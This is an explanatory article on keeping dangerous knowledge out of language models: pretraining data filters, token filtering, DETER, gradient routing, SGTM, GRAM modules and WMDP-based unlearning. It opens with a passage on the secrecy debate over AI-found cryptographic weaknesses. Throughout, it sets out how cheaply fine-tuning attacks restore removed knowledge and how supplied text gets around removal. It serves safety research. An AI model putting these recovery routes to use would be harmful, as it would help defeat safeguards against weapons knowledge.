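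The mathematician Elliot Glazer thought the result had never needed secrecy, and that everyone who had kept it quiet for weeks had caused an unnecessary panic. He seems largely right about the main lattice paper, because an attacker could not have used an algorithm that needs an impossibly large quantum computer. The best defence of the delay is that Anthropic could not know at the outset that the result was harmless. The company says it tested whether the method could be extended into a practical attack, and shared drafts with outside cryptographers and the government before publishing. These precautions were sensible, but they don't explain why Anthropic said nothing in public once the rumours had spread. It did not respond to CNN's request for comment.

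The blog thezvi defends Anthropic on other grounds, arguing that critics were blaming the company for what other people had written and that many had wrongly concluded from one harmless paper that nothing serious was happening. Two days later, the NSA disclosed that AI companies had found weaknesses in current encryption. Lyne thinks people merged this private report and the public lattice result into a single story of doom. He approves of how the companies handled the report, because they gave it to the government and the agencies then chose their words carefully.

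Knodel puts much of the blame on commentators. She wishes everyone had waited for Anthropic's papers, and notes that cryptographers already plan for any algorithm to be replaced. It is reasonable to ask people to wait when a publication date is near, but waiting is much harder when the details may stay secret for years, as they may with the weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic reported to the government.

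The companies defend that longer secrecy by saying they consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, while stressing the need to move "responsibly and quickly". ČT24's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI* relays the news site Axios's view that the companies meant their joint statement partly to calm fears and coordinate the public message. They had some need to do so, because on 4 December Martin Shkreli, a former pharmaceutical executive, had claimed as a prank that a proof existed that P = BQP, which would mean that ordinary computers can efficiently solve every problem that quantum computers can, including factoring. Chen had to deny it publicly. Because the real findings were secret, few outsiders could tell a false rumour from a true one without asking the companies.

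Even a warning without details gives attackers some information. An attacker who knows that current encryption has a weakness somewhere has less reason to give up early, as Mythos Preview did in its first runs against AES. The agencies and companies accepted that risk to make organisations hurry, but they withheld the names of the affected systems, even though those names would have helped organisations decide what to replace first.

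## How is a field filtered out of training data?

Removing cryptography from a model's training data would require filtering, which researchers have tested mainly on biology and medicine. They train one model on the filtered data and another on the full data, compare the two, and then measure how much retraining it takes to restore the missing knowledge.

### Building the filter

EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a joint project with the UK AI Security Institute, documents each step of filtering in unusual detail. The first step is to define the restricted field. The researchers took their definition from WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test whose questions border on weapons work without being dangerous themselves. One asks what attributes a bioterrorist agent needs to be effective. The test's makers had also collected 24,453 papers on the restricted topics and 66,360 on the rest of biology.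 The researchers acknowledge that borrowing this definition let them avoid the hardest part of a real filter, which is deciding where legitimate virology ends.

Next, the developer needs labelled examples to teach a classifier the difference. Scientific papers are not enough, because a web page or an exam on the same subject looks quite different. The researchers therefore had one language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles, and had a larger one label about 75,000 web documents. They added some documents on other subjects and trained the classifier on a total of 198,184 examples.

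Running a classifier over hundreds of millions of documents takes a lot of computing power, so a keyword search comes first. The researchers used a language model to list scientific terms that appear in 15,231 of the restricted papers but seldom in ordinary text. They kept a term only if at least 40 per cent of the papers that used it were restricted. This left 6,178 terms, some specific ("filoviruses") and some broad ("bioinformatics"). More than 90 per cent of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and stayed in the corpus without further checks.

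The classifier then estimates the probability that each chunk of a flagged document is restricted. The developer chooses a threshold, and the filter removes the whole document if any chunk exceeds it. With a threshold of 0.5, the two stages removed 0.94 per cent of the pretraining documents. The researchers mostly preferred 0.0105, which removes any document containing a chunk with more than about a 1 per cent chance of being restricted. They also built a stricter filter that skipped the classifier and deleted every document the keyword search had flagged, 8.42 per cent of the total.

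Finally, the developer trains a model from scratch, because a model already trained on the documents keeps what it learned from them. EleutherAI trained each of its models, which had 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. It used some text twice for the filtered models so that they had as much training as the matching unfiltered model. One run took about five days on 128 specialised chips.

The filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation, but the pretraining runs together used a computing contract worth $476,000. Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for the project, says in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that public studies of this kind are rare partly because they are expensive. She says AI companies could afford them but reveal little about their pretraining.

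### How small error rates become large numbers

A filter with low error rates can still make millions of mistakes. Suppose a corpus has 400 million documents, roughly the size of EleutherAI's, and 0.1 per cent of them are hazardous. That makes 400,000 hazardous documents and 399.6 million harmless ones. A keyword search that catches 95 per cent of the hazardous documents (its recall) removes 380,000 and leaves 20,000 in the corpus. If it also catches 8 per cent of the harmless documents (its false-positive rate), it removes about 32 million of those. Only about one in 85 of the documents it removes is hazardous.

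A classifier can then check the documents flagged by the keyword search. It might, for example, correctly identify 98 per cent of the hazardous documents among them and clear 95 per cent of the harmless ones.

| Invented example | Hazardous documents left in | Harmless documents removed | Hazardous share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords only | 20,000 | 32 million | 1.2% |
| Keywords, then classifier | 27,600 | 1.6 million | 19% |

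The classifier keeps about 30 million more harmless documents but also lets through 7,600 more hazardous ones. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the documents contain. The harmless documents that a filter removes are mostly about subjects close to the hazardous one, so a filter that removes 8 per cent of the corpus might remove most of its microbiology.

The effect of the hazardous documents left behind is harder to judge. They are nearly as numerous as the papers EleutherAI later used to retrain its filtered models. But they make up only about one document in 18,000, and a model learns a fact by encountering it repeatedly and forgets it in between. Twenty thousand documents would probably teach the model a protocol if they were all copies of it, but might teach it little if each covered a different subject.

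In a test, EleutherAI's keyword search found 98 per cent of the restricted documents. However, only 44 per cent of the documents it flagged were restricted, even though restricted documents made up more than a third of the test set, a much higher share than on the web. In the real corpus of 410 million documents, the strict filter removed about 34.5 million, while the classifier with a threshold of 0.5 would have removed about 3.9 million. If the classifier was roughly right at that threshold, nearly nine in ten of the strict filter's removals were unnecessary.

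### What the filtered models still knew

Multiple-choice tests can overstate a model's knowledge. On WMDP-Bio, always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing among the four options. EleutherAI removed 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. It also used a second method that presents each answer separately, measures the probability the model assigns to it, and counts the most probable answer as the model's choice.

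| Filter | Multiple choice | Options scored separately | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Keywords only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Keywords, with classifier in midtraining | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Keywords and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

When the researchers scored the options separately, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. On multiple choice they stayed about ten points above chance. Test-taking tricks that the researchers had not managed to exclude may explain this, though some biology from the retained text could also have helped. General ability hardly changed, and the differences between filters are too small to say much about which is best. The unfiltered model was not very good at WMDP-Bio either, so these results don't show what filtering would do to a model that could otherwise do real virology.

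More importantly, the researchers report that the filtered models resisted tampering throughout 10,000 steps of retraining on the restricted papers, a total of 305 million tokens. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid one such safeguard but had no effect on the filtered models.

That is a large improvement, but 10,000 steps are cheap. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one such run would take about ten hours on a single high-end chip and cost about $50, and they treat it as enough to reverse the filter. EleutherAI concedes that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands, and expects the real obstacle to be getting suitable text. Producing the WMDP papers and tests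 cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble. An attacker who already has the text doesn't face that obstacle, though.

The filtered models could still answer restricted questions when the prompt supplied the relevant abstract. EleutherAI could prevent this by adding a safeguard that scrambles the model's internal activity on dangerous text. But when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the abstract, every combination of defences failed. A company that keeps its weights private could make use of the model's ability to answer from supplied text by giving vetted users a database of the missing material and everyone else the filtered model alone.

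In another experiment, EleutherAI tested whether teaching a model false information protects better than leaving it ignorant. Researchers had a language model rewrite the restricted papers with errors, then added the results to midtraining. The false papers did not substantially suppress the restricted knowledge, and training on them often raised scores on the restricted test. The researchers suspect that biological-sounding text helped the models exploit patterns in the questions, and that the errors did not form a coherent false belief because they were invented separately for each paper.

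Filtering also seems to work better for some targets than others. Other groups have removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. EleutherAI's explanation is that a model can be rude or try to comply with a harmful request without any precise information, but needs it to answer a question about a particular virus. Only a small share of documents contains that information, so removing them makes a difference. This explanation is speculative, but if it is right, it is discouraging for mathematics, where a model's ability depends as much on general reasoning as on particular facts.

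Anthropic reported a test of a broader filter in the same month, August 2025. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to remove information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained models from scratch on what remained. The filter reduced accuracy on a test of harmful abilities by 33 per cent relative to random guessing, while preserving useful abilities. That percentage is a share of the unfiltered model's lead over chance, so the absolute drop in accuracy may be much smaller. On a four-option test, where guessing scores 25 per cent, a fall from 34 to 31 per cent would count as a one-third reduction, because the lead would shrink from nine points to six.

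### Filtering words instead of documents

A document filter must keep or delete a whole page, but dangerous and harmless material often appear on the same page. An article on growing vegetables in water may have one sentence on *E. coli*. Models can learn from such fragments. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, learned basic French from phrases scattered through English pages.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered out individual tokens. They chose medicine as the restricted field and wanted the models to keep their knowledge of biology and everything else. Medicine stood in for a dangerous field because models small enough for them to train have no dangerous abilities to measure. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights.

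Labelling tokens is harder than labelling documents, because a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. Rathi and Radford used a tool that breaks an existing language model's internal activity into thousands of features, each of which responds to a recognisable kind of text, and identified 600 medical features. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them, or if it activated one and was next to a medical token. They then used these labels to train a small classifier that uses the text on both sides of a token to label it.

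They then tried two treatments. In loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens but is not trained to predict them. Removal also replaces each medical token with a blank placeholder, so the model never sees the token, but this leaves gaps in the text.

For the same loss of medical knowledge, both treatments removed less knowledge of biology than document filtering did. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models also grew as the models got larger. Rathi and Radford measured this gap by calculating how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text only as well as the filtered one. For the largest model with token removal, the unfiltered model would need one seven-thousandth of the computation used to train the filtered model, which they call a 7,000-fold compute slowdown. With document filtering, the slowdown was about 30-fold.

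The 7,000 figure needs some caution because it is larger than the whole range of computation the study's models covered, so it appears to depend on extending a trend line. It also describes how far behind the filtered model is, not how hard it would be for an attacker to help it catch up.

Other tests support the same conclusion. On two sets of medical exam questions, the largest filtered models scored close to guessing. Models with token filtering answered health questions in writing, and were correct no more than a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. One described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Scores fell slightly in biology but not noticeably in other subjects.

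The results were more modest when the filtered models were retrained on medical text. Rathi and Radford counted the tokens each of the largest models needed to match its unfiltered counterpart, and compared filtering with RMU, a leading unlearning method. Models trained with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens as those treated with RMU, but models trained with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as many. Document filtering therefore had only a small advantage over unlearning here, whereas filtering's advantage had looked very large in EleutherAI's experiments.

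When trained to refuse medical questions, the model with token removal learned to refuse them twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing much else. This surprised Rathi and Radford, who had expected that a model ignorant of medicine would be hard to train this way because it would not recognise the questions. The model with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think that a filtered model only has to tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones, which is easy. It may not be able to distinguish topics within the restricted field, so a developer could not easily train it to refuse questions on one branch of medicine and answer those on another.

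Mislabelled tokens weaken a filter considerably. When Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some of their classifier's labels, the first few errors had the largest effect. Their best classifier already disagreed with its reference labels on 11 per cent of tokens. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold to remove more text. A large enough model can still learn the retained fields from what is left, but its performance in them suffers. Rathi and Radford also warn that much larger models might learn a dangerous ability from the few examples the filter misses, which would reverse the favourable trend with size. Their classifier also detects text about medicine, so it may miss text that teaches a model to do medicine without mentioning it.

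### Filtering viruses out of protein models

Filtering should work about as well as it can on a protein database, because each entry comes from a known organism. This makes the data to be removed much easier to define and label than in a language model's training text, where all subjects are mixed together. Maiwald and colleagues used protein data to measure how close retraining brings a filtered model to one that was never filtered, a question the work on Evo 2 had left open.

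The researchers trained versions of ESM-2 with 8 million to 3 billion weights. ESM-2 is a model that learns to fill in missing parts of protein sequences. The broadest filter removed all viral proteins and any closely related proteins in other organisms, and the narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans. The researchers then tested how well the models could fill in viral proteins, predict the effects of mutations, and infer which parts of a protein touch each other.

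Filtering made the models worse at viral proteins and barely affected the rest. The measure for mutations was a rank correlation, which is 1 when a model puts mutations in exactly the right order and 0 when its order is no better than random. On viral proteins, the correlation rose by 0.196 from the smallest to the largest unfiltered model but by only 0.071 between the corresponding filtered models, so filtering removed most of the benefit of a larger model. On non-viral proteins, the correlation rose by about 0.23 with or without filtering.

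But the effect was very uneven. Most of the decline in performance was on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. Predictions of mutation effects hardly changed for the family that includes influenza. Filtering generally did the most harm to predictions for families that the unfiltered models handled better, and a filter cannot remove an ability that a model would not have had. So filtering this generation of models may do little about some of the viruses that worry people most, although it could matter more for a better model.

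In models with 650 million weights, the broadest filter deleted 42 times as many entries as the narrowest but had only about 1.6 times the effect on the ability to fill in viral proteins. When a filter removed only some viral families, the models mostly kept this ability for the others. This is encouraging for proposals such as the Biosecurity Data Levels, which would restrict data on selected viruses, because a model apparently cannot learn much about one family from data on the others.

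Further training on the missing families restored nearly all of the lost performance, at a cost of $47 to $79 for the largest model in the most expensive case. Non-viral performance declined slightly during this training. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models. For these models, it is trivial to anyone with the skills and the sequences, and most of the sequences are public.

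Further training without viral data also restored part of the forbidden ability, which is measurable evidence that knowledge of viral and non-viral proteins is entangled. When the researchers trained the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins, its viral predictions improved enough to close 63 per cent of the gap to the original unfiltered model. On a separate set of viral tests, it closed 33 per cent of the gap. The same extra training would have improved an unfiltered model too, so the filtered one remained behind.

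Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once and used a single design, which they acknowledge is relatively weak on viruses. Their tests measure how accurately the models predict, and nobody knows how a given loss of accuracy would affect someone trying to design a dangerous pathogen.

### DETER: pushing against a field during pretraining

Filtering withholds material from a model but does not train it to do badly in the restricted field. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) adds such training by applying some of the documents that the filter removed in reverse.

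In simplified form, with θ for the weights, η for the size of the step and *L* for the model's error in predicting text, an ordinary training step is

θ ← θ − η ∇*L*(retained text).

The gradient ∇*L* is the direction in which the error grows fastest, and the minus sign moves the weights the other way. After every 50 such steps, DETER takes one suppression step:

θ ← θ + *c*η ∇*L*(restricted text).

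The plus sign makes the model worse at predicting the restricted text, and *c* sets the strength of the step. In most of the main experiments *c* was 5, and for the largest model it was 3. Researchers had previously tried such steps on finished models and often damaged their general ability. During pretraining, the ordinary steps in between keep repairing that damage.

Glarou and Jaggi also used medicine as the restricted field. A classifier ranked the documents in a web corpus by medical content, and the filter removed the most medical ones, which made up 20 per cent of the corpus's tokens. The suppression steps used only the most medical quarter of that material. The researchers then retrained each model on PubMed, a database of medical papers, until it predicted unseen PubMed text as well as an unfiltered model did. The table shows how many million tokens this took.

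| Model weights | Document filter | Token filter | Document filter, then RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest model size, recovery took a little over 20 times as much training with suppression as with document filtering alone, and this advantage grew with every increase in size. The damage was mostly confined to medicine, and predictions of general text were almost as good as the unfiltered model's. Suppression harmed performance in biology somewhat more than document filtering did, but less than token filtering did at the largest size.

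These are small amounts of text, however. Retraining on about one novel's worth of text undid a document filter, and about twenty novels' worth undid DETER, at roughly three-quarters of a word per token. Two million tokens are about 0.01 per cent of what the largest model was pretrained on. DETER's lead also depends on the measure. On medical questions, the model with token filtering had caught up with DETER by the end of the retraining, even though it had recovered on PubMed text with about a ninth as many tokens.

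A side experiment in the study shows why such methods should also be judged by whether the suppression survives retraining. Training software keeps a running record of recent gradients, which influences the size and direction of each step. When ordinary and suppression steps shared one record, the model looked far more ignorant of medicine at the end of pretraining, but nearly all of the extra ignorance disappeared within the first few steps of retraining. The model also lost much more of its knowledge of biology. With separate records, the suppression looked weaker but lasted at least about as long.

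Classifier errors can do more harm under DETER than in ordinary filtering. If the classifier mistakes a biology article for a medical one, ordinary filtering only leaves the article out of the training data, but DETER may also train the model against it. Glarou and Jaggi have not tested how sensitive the method is to such errors. They also have not tested it on a dangerous field, on larger models, or with more than one pretraining run per setting.

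### Why the recovery figures disagree

Filtering still held in EleutherAI's models after 305 million tokens of retraining, but in Glarou and Jaggi's it failed after 100,000, about 3,000 times fewer. The models differ in size and training, but the difference in what was measured probably explains more of the gap. EleutherAI tested whether a model knew particular facts. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical papers, which depends partly on facts and partly on vocabulary and style. A model that already knows English and some biology can learn the style of a medical paper long before it can answer a hard question about one.

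If so, the smaller number makes restoring a useful ability look easier than it is. The larger number could still be too high, since a better attack might need fewer tokens, and each study tried only some of the possible attacks. What a failed attempt at recovery proves is a question for auditors. The studies agree more closely on cost. None of these filters has yet been shown to force an attacker who has the weights, the missing text and some skill to spend more than the price of a cheap laptop.

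### Has anyone filtered out mathematics?

No published study appears to have removed mathematics from training data because it was considered dangerous, then measured how well the restriction held. The closest is *Nothing from Something* (2026), which investigates whether a language model can discover the number zero. The researchers needed a model pretrained without mathematics, so they took a public corpus of English web pages and removed every text containing characters foreign to ordinary prose, such as + and =, unless those characters appeared in common date or time formats. They later trained the model on arithmetic.

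The rule was meant for studying discovery and is too crude for a safety filter. It would delete a shopping page with a plus sign in a product name but keep a proof written entirely in words. It would also remove far too much if the goal were to filter out codebreaking, because a developer would want to keep nearly all of mathematics.

It has also proved practical to do the reverse, keeping one field and excluding as much else as possible. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes a model specialised in mathematics, trained on 236 billion tokens from a corpus with as little non-mathematical material as its developers could manage. They kept enough variety of language for the model to understand problems in different styles, and included artificial textbooks, lecture notes and conversations between teachers and students. This resembles the training that Hubinger proposed for STEM AI.

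Each step of the pipeline would be harder for codebreaking than it was for virology, because the filter would have to separate one part of mathematics from the rest. The keyword search would flag too many harmless documents, since words such as "key", "signature" and "lattice" are common in them. A classifier that uses context could correct most of those errors, but it would still miss general research such as the work behind the attack on HAWK. Protein models needed data on a particular viral family to perform well on that family, but mathematical knowledge is unlikely to divide so neatly by topic.

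A developer would also have to filter the problems used in reinforcement learning. Removing number theory problems, for example, would make the model worse at mathematics that the developer wants it to be able to do.

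## Can knowledge be confined to removable weights or erased later?

A filtered model has one fixed set of abilities. A developer who wants to offer virology to vetted laboratories and withhold it from everyone else has to pretrain two models, one on the full corpus and one on the filtered corpus. With four restricted fields, customers might need any of 16 combinations of allowed and withheld fields, and each combination requires its own pretraining run. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the cost of even a second run as prohibitive for the largest models.

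A developer can avoid those extra runs by training one model on everything and removing the restricted knowledge later. Gradient routing steers what the model learns from restricted text into a small set of weights during pretraining, and the developer can later delete those weights. Unlearning instead tries to erase the knowledge from a model that was trained in the ordinary way.

### Which weights predict and which weights learn

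In ordinary pretraining, all of the weights help to predict the next token, and all of them change slightly to reduce the error. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method of the same name that restricts which weights change. When the model trains on a virology paper, for example, all of the weights help to make the prediction, but only the removable ones are updated.

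In symbols, the update for each weight θᵢ is

θᵢ ← θᵢ − η mᵢ ∂*L*/∂θᵢ,

where η is the size of the step, *L* is the prediction error and mᵢ is a mask. On restricted text, mᵢ is 1 for the removable weights and 0 for the general ones. If every mᵢ is 1, this is an ordinary training step.

A toy model illustrates the effect. It predicts a + b, where a is a general weight and b is a removable one. Training on general text has already brought a to 4, b starts at 0, and the right answer for a certain restricted text is 10. The error is ½(a + b − 10)², so the gradient is a + b − 10 for both weights, and the learning rate η is 0.5.

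| Training on the restricted text | a | b | Prediction | Prediction once b is deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| One ordinary step | 7 | 3 | 10 | 7 |
| One routed step | 4 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| Three routed steps | 4 | 5.25 | 9.25 | 4 |

After the ordinary step, deleting b undoes only half of what the model learned, because the other half went into a. After the routed steps, deleting b returns the prediction to 4, as if the model had never trained on the text.

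Routing can also help with unlabelled restricted text. Suppose that after the three routed steps the model trains on another copy of the text without a label, so both weights may change. The remaining error is small, so a moves only from 4 to 4.375. If a filter had missed the same copy, there would have been no b to correct part of the error, and repeated training would have pushed a to 10.

Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. Labelled examples build up knowledge in the removable weights, and that knowledge helps to predict similar text, which leaves little error to change the general weights. Absorption looks automatic in the toy model because that model contains only one fact. In a real model, it works only if the removable weights hold knowledge broad enough to help predict new text.

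There is some evidence that when one word is routed to a chosen part of a model, related words become associated with that part too. In a model with 303 million weights, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to one position in the model's internal activity. Words they had not routed, such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento", became associated with the same position.

Their test on virology gave less clean results. In a model with about 700 million weights, they routed 20 words, including "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons damaged predictions of ordinary text even more than predictions of virology, so the researchers had to repair the model with brief further training. They then retrained it on two virology passages, which is a very weak attempt to restore the deleted knowledge. Afterward, its error on virology was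 still 0.18 above the original level, compared with 0.03 for ordinary text. The gap barely shrank when they left the 20 routed words out of the calculation, so the model had lost more than the ability to predict those words.

### Selective Gradient Masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduces a version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM) that does less damage to the rest of the model. SGTM treats text in one of three ways, depending on how sure the developer is about the label.

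| Text | Weights that predict | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly restricted | All | Removable only |
| Clearly retained | General only | General only |
| Uncertain | All | All |

Switching off the removable weights for some of the retained text trains the general weights to work without them, so deleting them later causes less disruption. Most text can go in the uncertain group, which held 90 per cent of the retained text in one experiment.

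In the first experiment, the researchers trained a model with 64 million weights on 1.2 billion tokens of simple children's stories in English and Spanish, and tried to remove its Spanish. Spanish is a convenient stand-in for a dangerous field because it is clear which stories are in Spanish, so the researchers could hide a known share of the labels and see what happened.

The researchers hid the labels of 20 per cent of the Spanish text, so the model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After they deleted the removable weights, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens. In effect, less than 1 per cent of the unlabelled material had leaked into the general weights, whereas all of it would have with a filter. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, though all of these are tiny by current standards.

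SGTM made the model slightly worse at English. It finished training about as good at English as a model trained with a 99 per cent accurate filter had been four-fifths of the way through.

In a second, more realistic experiment, the researchers trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology, using topic labels from Wikipedia's own classifier. They compared SGTM with a narrow filter, which removed only biology articles, and a broad one, which also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The SGTM model ended up knowing less biology than either filtered model. In the neighbouring sciences, it did better than the broadly filtered model but worse than the narrowly filtered one. It therefore seems to have learned some chemistry and medicine from articles without absorbing as much of the biology in them. The SGTM model would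 have needed about 5 or 6 per cent more computation to match an ordinary model's general knowledge.

Shilov and colleagues then retrained each model on an equal mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology text as well as the unfiltered model did. The retrained models included one treated with RMU, the unlearning method used in the filtering experiments on medicine.

| Method | Retraining steps | Biology tokens |
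|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Narrow filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Broad filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

Relearning biology took seven times as many steps after SGTM as after RMU, and about as many as after the broad filter. The Wikipedia corpus contained only about 137 million tokens of biology, so the model needed roughly two-thirds as much biology text to relearn the subject as it would have needed to learn it originally. A method of this kind can't be expected to do much better, since a model that knows no biology can always learn it.

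The sevenfold figure may not hold in other settings. Rathi and Radford found that document filtering was only 1.5 times as hard to undo as RMU when the restricted field was medicine. Part of SGTM's resistance may come from its slightly weaker general ability. When Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with filtered models that they had stopped training early, at the same level of general knowledge, its recovery eventually followed the same course as the narrow filter's. They measured only how well the models predicted text, because models this small score too poorly on tests of dangerous knowledge for the results to mean much.

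### GRAM and switchable fields

SGTM's experiments used one removable set of weights. GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules) gives each restricted field its own set. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which the company AE Studio developed with Anthropic.

GRAM adds a small group of extra neurons, called a module, to every layer for each restricted field. If *h* is the input to a layer's neurons, their output is

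core(*h*) + s₁ module₁(*h*) + s₂ module₂(*h*) + …,

where each s is 1 if the developer has switched that module on and 0 otherwise. On a virology paper, the core and the virology module predict together, and the virology module learns. On general text, the core learns, and the developer occasionally switches on a random module as well so that the core performs steadily whichever modules are present.

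According to Anthropic's summary, the general weights are frozen while the model learns from restricted text, but in the experiments they also learned from 30 to 50 per cent of the restricted batches. Roland and colleagues chose this as a compromise. They measured performance by the compute ratio, which is the fraction of its training an ordinary model needs to predict the same text as well as the tested model does. A ratio of 0.5 matches the ordinary model halfway through training, and 1 matches the finished model. In a test on children's stories, when the general weights never learned from restricted batches, the ratio was 0.88 for topics the developer kept and 0.69 for topics the developer removed. When the general weights learned from every restricted batch, the ratios rose to 1.04 and 0.89, so the model also got better at the topics it was supposed to lose.

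The main version of that test used stories on 48 topics, such as alien encounters, four of which had modules. The researchers compared GRAM with filtering and with MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about restricted text.

| Compute ratio | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
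| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM and filtering are nearly indistinguishable here. But even the filtered model predicted a topic it had never seen as well as an ordinary model that was more than three-quarters of the way through training. Children's stories about different topics are mostly alike, so there was little topic-specific knowledge to remove.

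The next test used real dual-use fields. A model with 800 million weights was trained on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens from each of four fields: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Lisp, which is rare in ordinary code, stood in for specialised or secret software. GRAM again came close to filtering in both what the model kept and what it lost. After a small amount of retraining, GRAM and filtering still worked well, but MaxEnt's effect mostly disappeared.

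One GRAM run can yield 16 configurations, since each of the four modules can be on or off. The main comparison covered five of them, one with no modules on and four with a single module on. Producing these five took five pretraining runs with filtering and one with GRAM. The researchers also switched on all four modules together, a combination not used in training, and virology performance stayed the same. This makes it plausible that the remaining combinations would work too.

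A simpler method matched GRAM in most respects. The researchers trained a model on general text alone, froze it, and trained a small add-on for each field using LoRA, a standard technique. GRAM was better when several fields were switched on at once, and much better when labels were missing. With half of the labels removed at random, GRAM's compute ratio on the removed fields was 0.60 (lower is better), compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. GRAM's general performance was slightly lower, at 0.96 against 0.99 for filtering.

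This is the strongest result in GRAM's favour, but real labelling errors are not random. A classifier tends to miss the documents that look least like its training examples, and a module trained on the same examples is also least likely to absorb those documents. Roland and colleagues list such errors among their open questions.

### Larger models

Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size. As the models grew, their performance in the removed fields fell further behind that of an ordinary model of the same size, and a fixed amount of retraining restored less of the lost performance.

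Some of that second trend comes from the test's design. Every model received the same half a million tokens of retraining text per field, while the amount of restricted text in pretraining grew with model size. The retraining text was about a fifth of what the smallest model's ordinary counterpart saw in each field, but only about 0.2 per cent of what the largest model's counterpart saw. An attacker with a larger model would presumably use more text. The two largest sizes also had only one training run each.

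The first trend is also relative, because the compute ratio compares each model with an ordinary model of the same size. In absolute terms, larger models were still better at the fields removed from them. A developer worried about a particular dangerous task needs to know whether the model can do it, and a low ratio does not rule that out if the ordinary model is very capable. Some of the restricted ability may also follow from general knowledge, in which case no arrangement of modules can separate the two cleanly.

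GRAM has not been used in any production model, and Anthropic is "not sure it ever will be". The method would further complicate the training process, which is already complicated, and nobody has yet worked out how to fine-tune a GRAM model into a chatbot without weakening the separation between the removable weights and the rest of the model.

### Who holds the modules

Modules would make trusted access more precise. A company could run one model for everyone and switch on the virology module only for approved laboratories. For an open-weight release, it could delete the restricted modules before publishing the rest.

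Either arrangement depends on keeping the deleted or switched-off modules safe. A thief who copied the complete model would get the modules for every field. If the general weights were released publicly, a stolen module that was trained with them would also work with any public copy. In the 800-million-weight model, each module had about 49 million weights, so it would be a much smaller file to steal than the whole model.

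A model without its virology module can still read virology material that a user supplies. According to a reply to a reader's question under Roland and colleagues' announcement, removal is still useful because the developer of a closed model can watch for such material and step in before the model uses it. The developer of an open-weight model cannot do this.

### WMDP and the first attempts to erase hazardous knowledge

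Unlearning began as a response to privacy law that would remove a person's data from a trained model without retraining it. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) applied it to knowledge about weapons. AI companies already tested their models for dangerous knowledge, but they kept most of those tests private, so outsiders could not use them to compare unlearning methods.

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a set of about 4,000 four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Specialists wrote out how an attack might proceed. For a cyberattack, the stages are gathering information about a target, finding a weakness and building a tool to exploit it, breaking in, and acting once inside. The specialists then wrote questions about what an attacker would need to know at each stage, and at least two experts from different organisations checked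 every question.

A public test of dangerous knowledge could help attackers, so WMDP's questions avoid the most dangerous material. Li and colleagues sorted knowledge into three levels: general science that a model should keep, such as the role of mitochondria in a cell; an intermediate level, including expert virology and the analysis of software for weaknesses; and actual instructions for a weapon, which are too dangerous to include in the test. WMDP covers the intermediate level. Its questions concern steps towards the most dangerous knowledge, components of it, or topics close to it, because Li and colleagues expected a model that lost these to lose much of the most dangerous knowledge too. They also favoured knowledge useful mainly for attack, since removing knowledge of laboratory safety, for example, would harm legitimate users.

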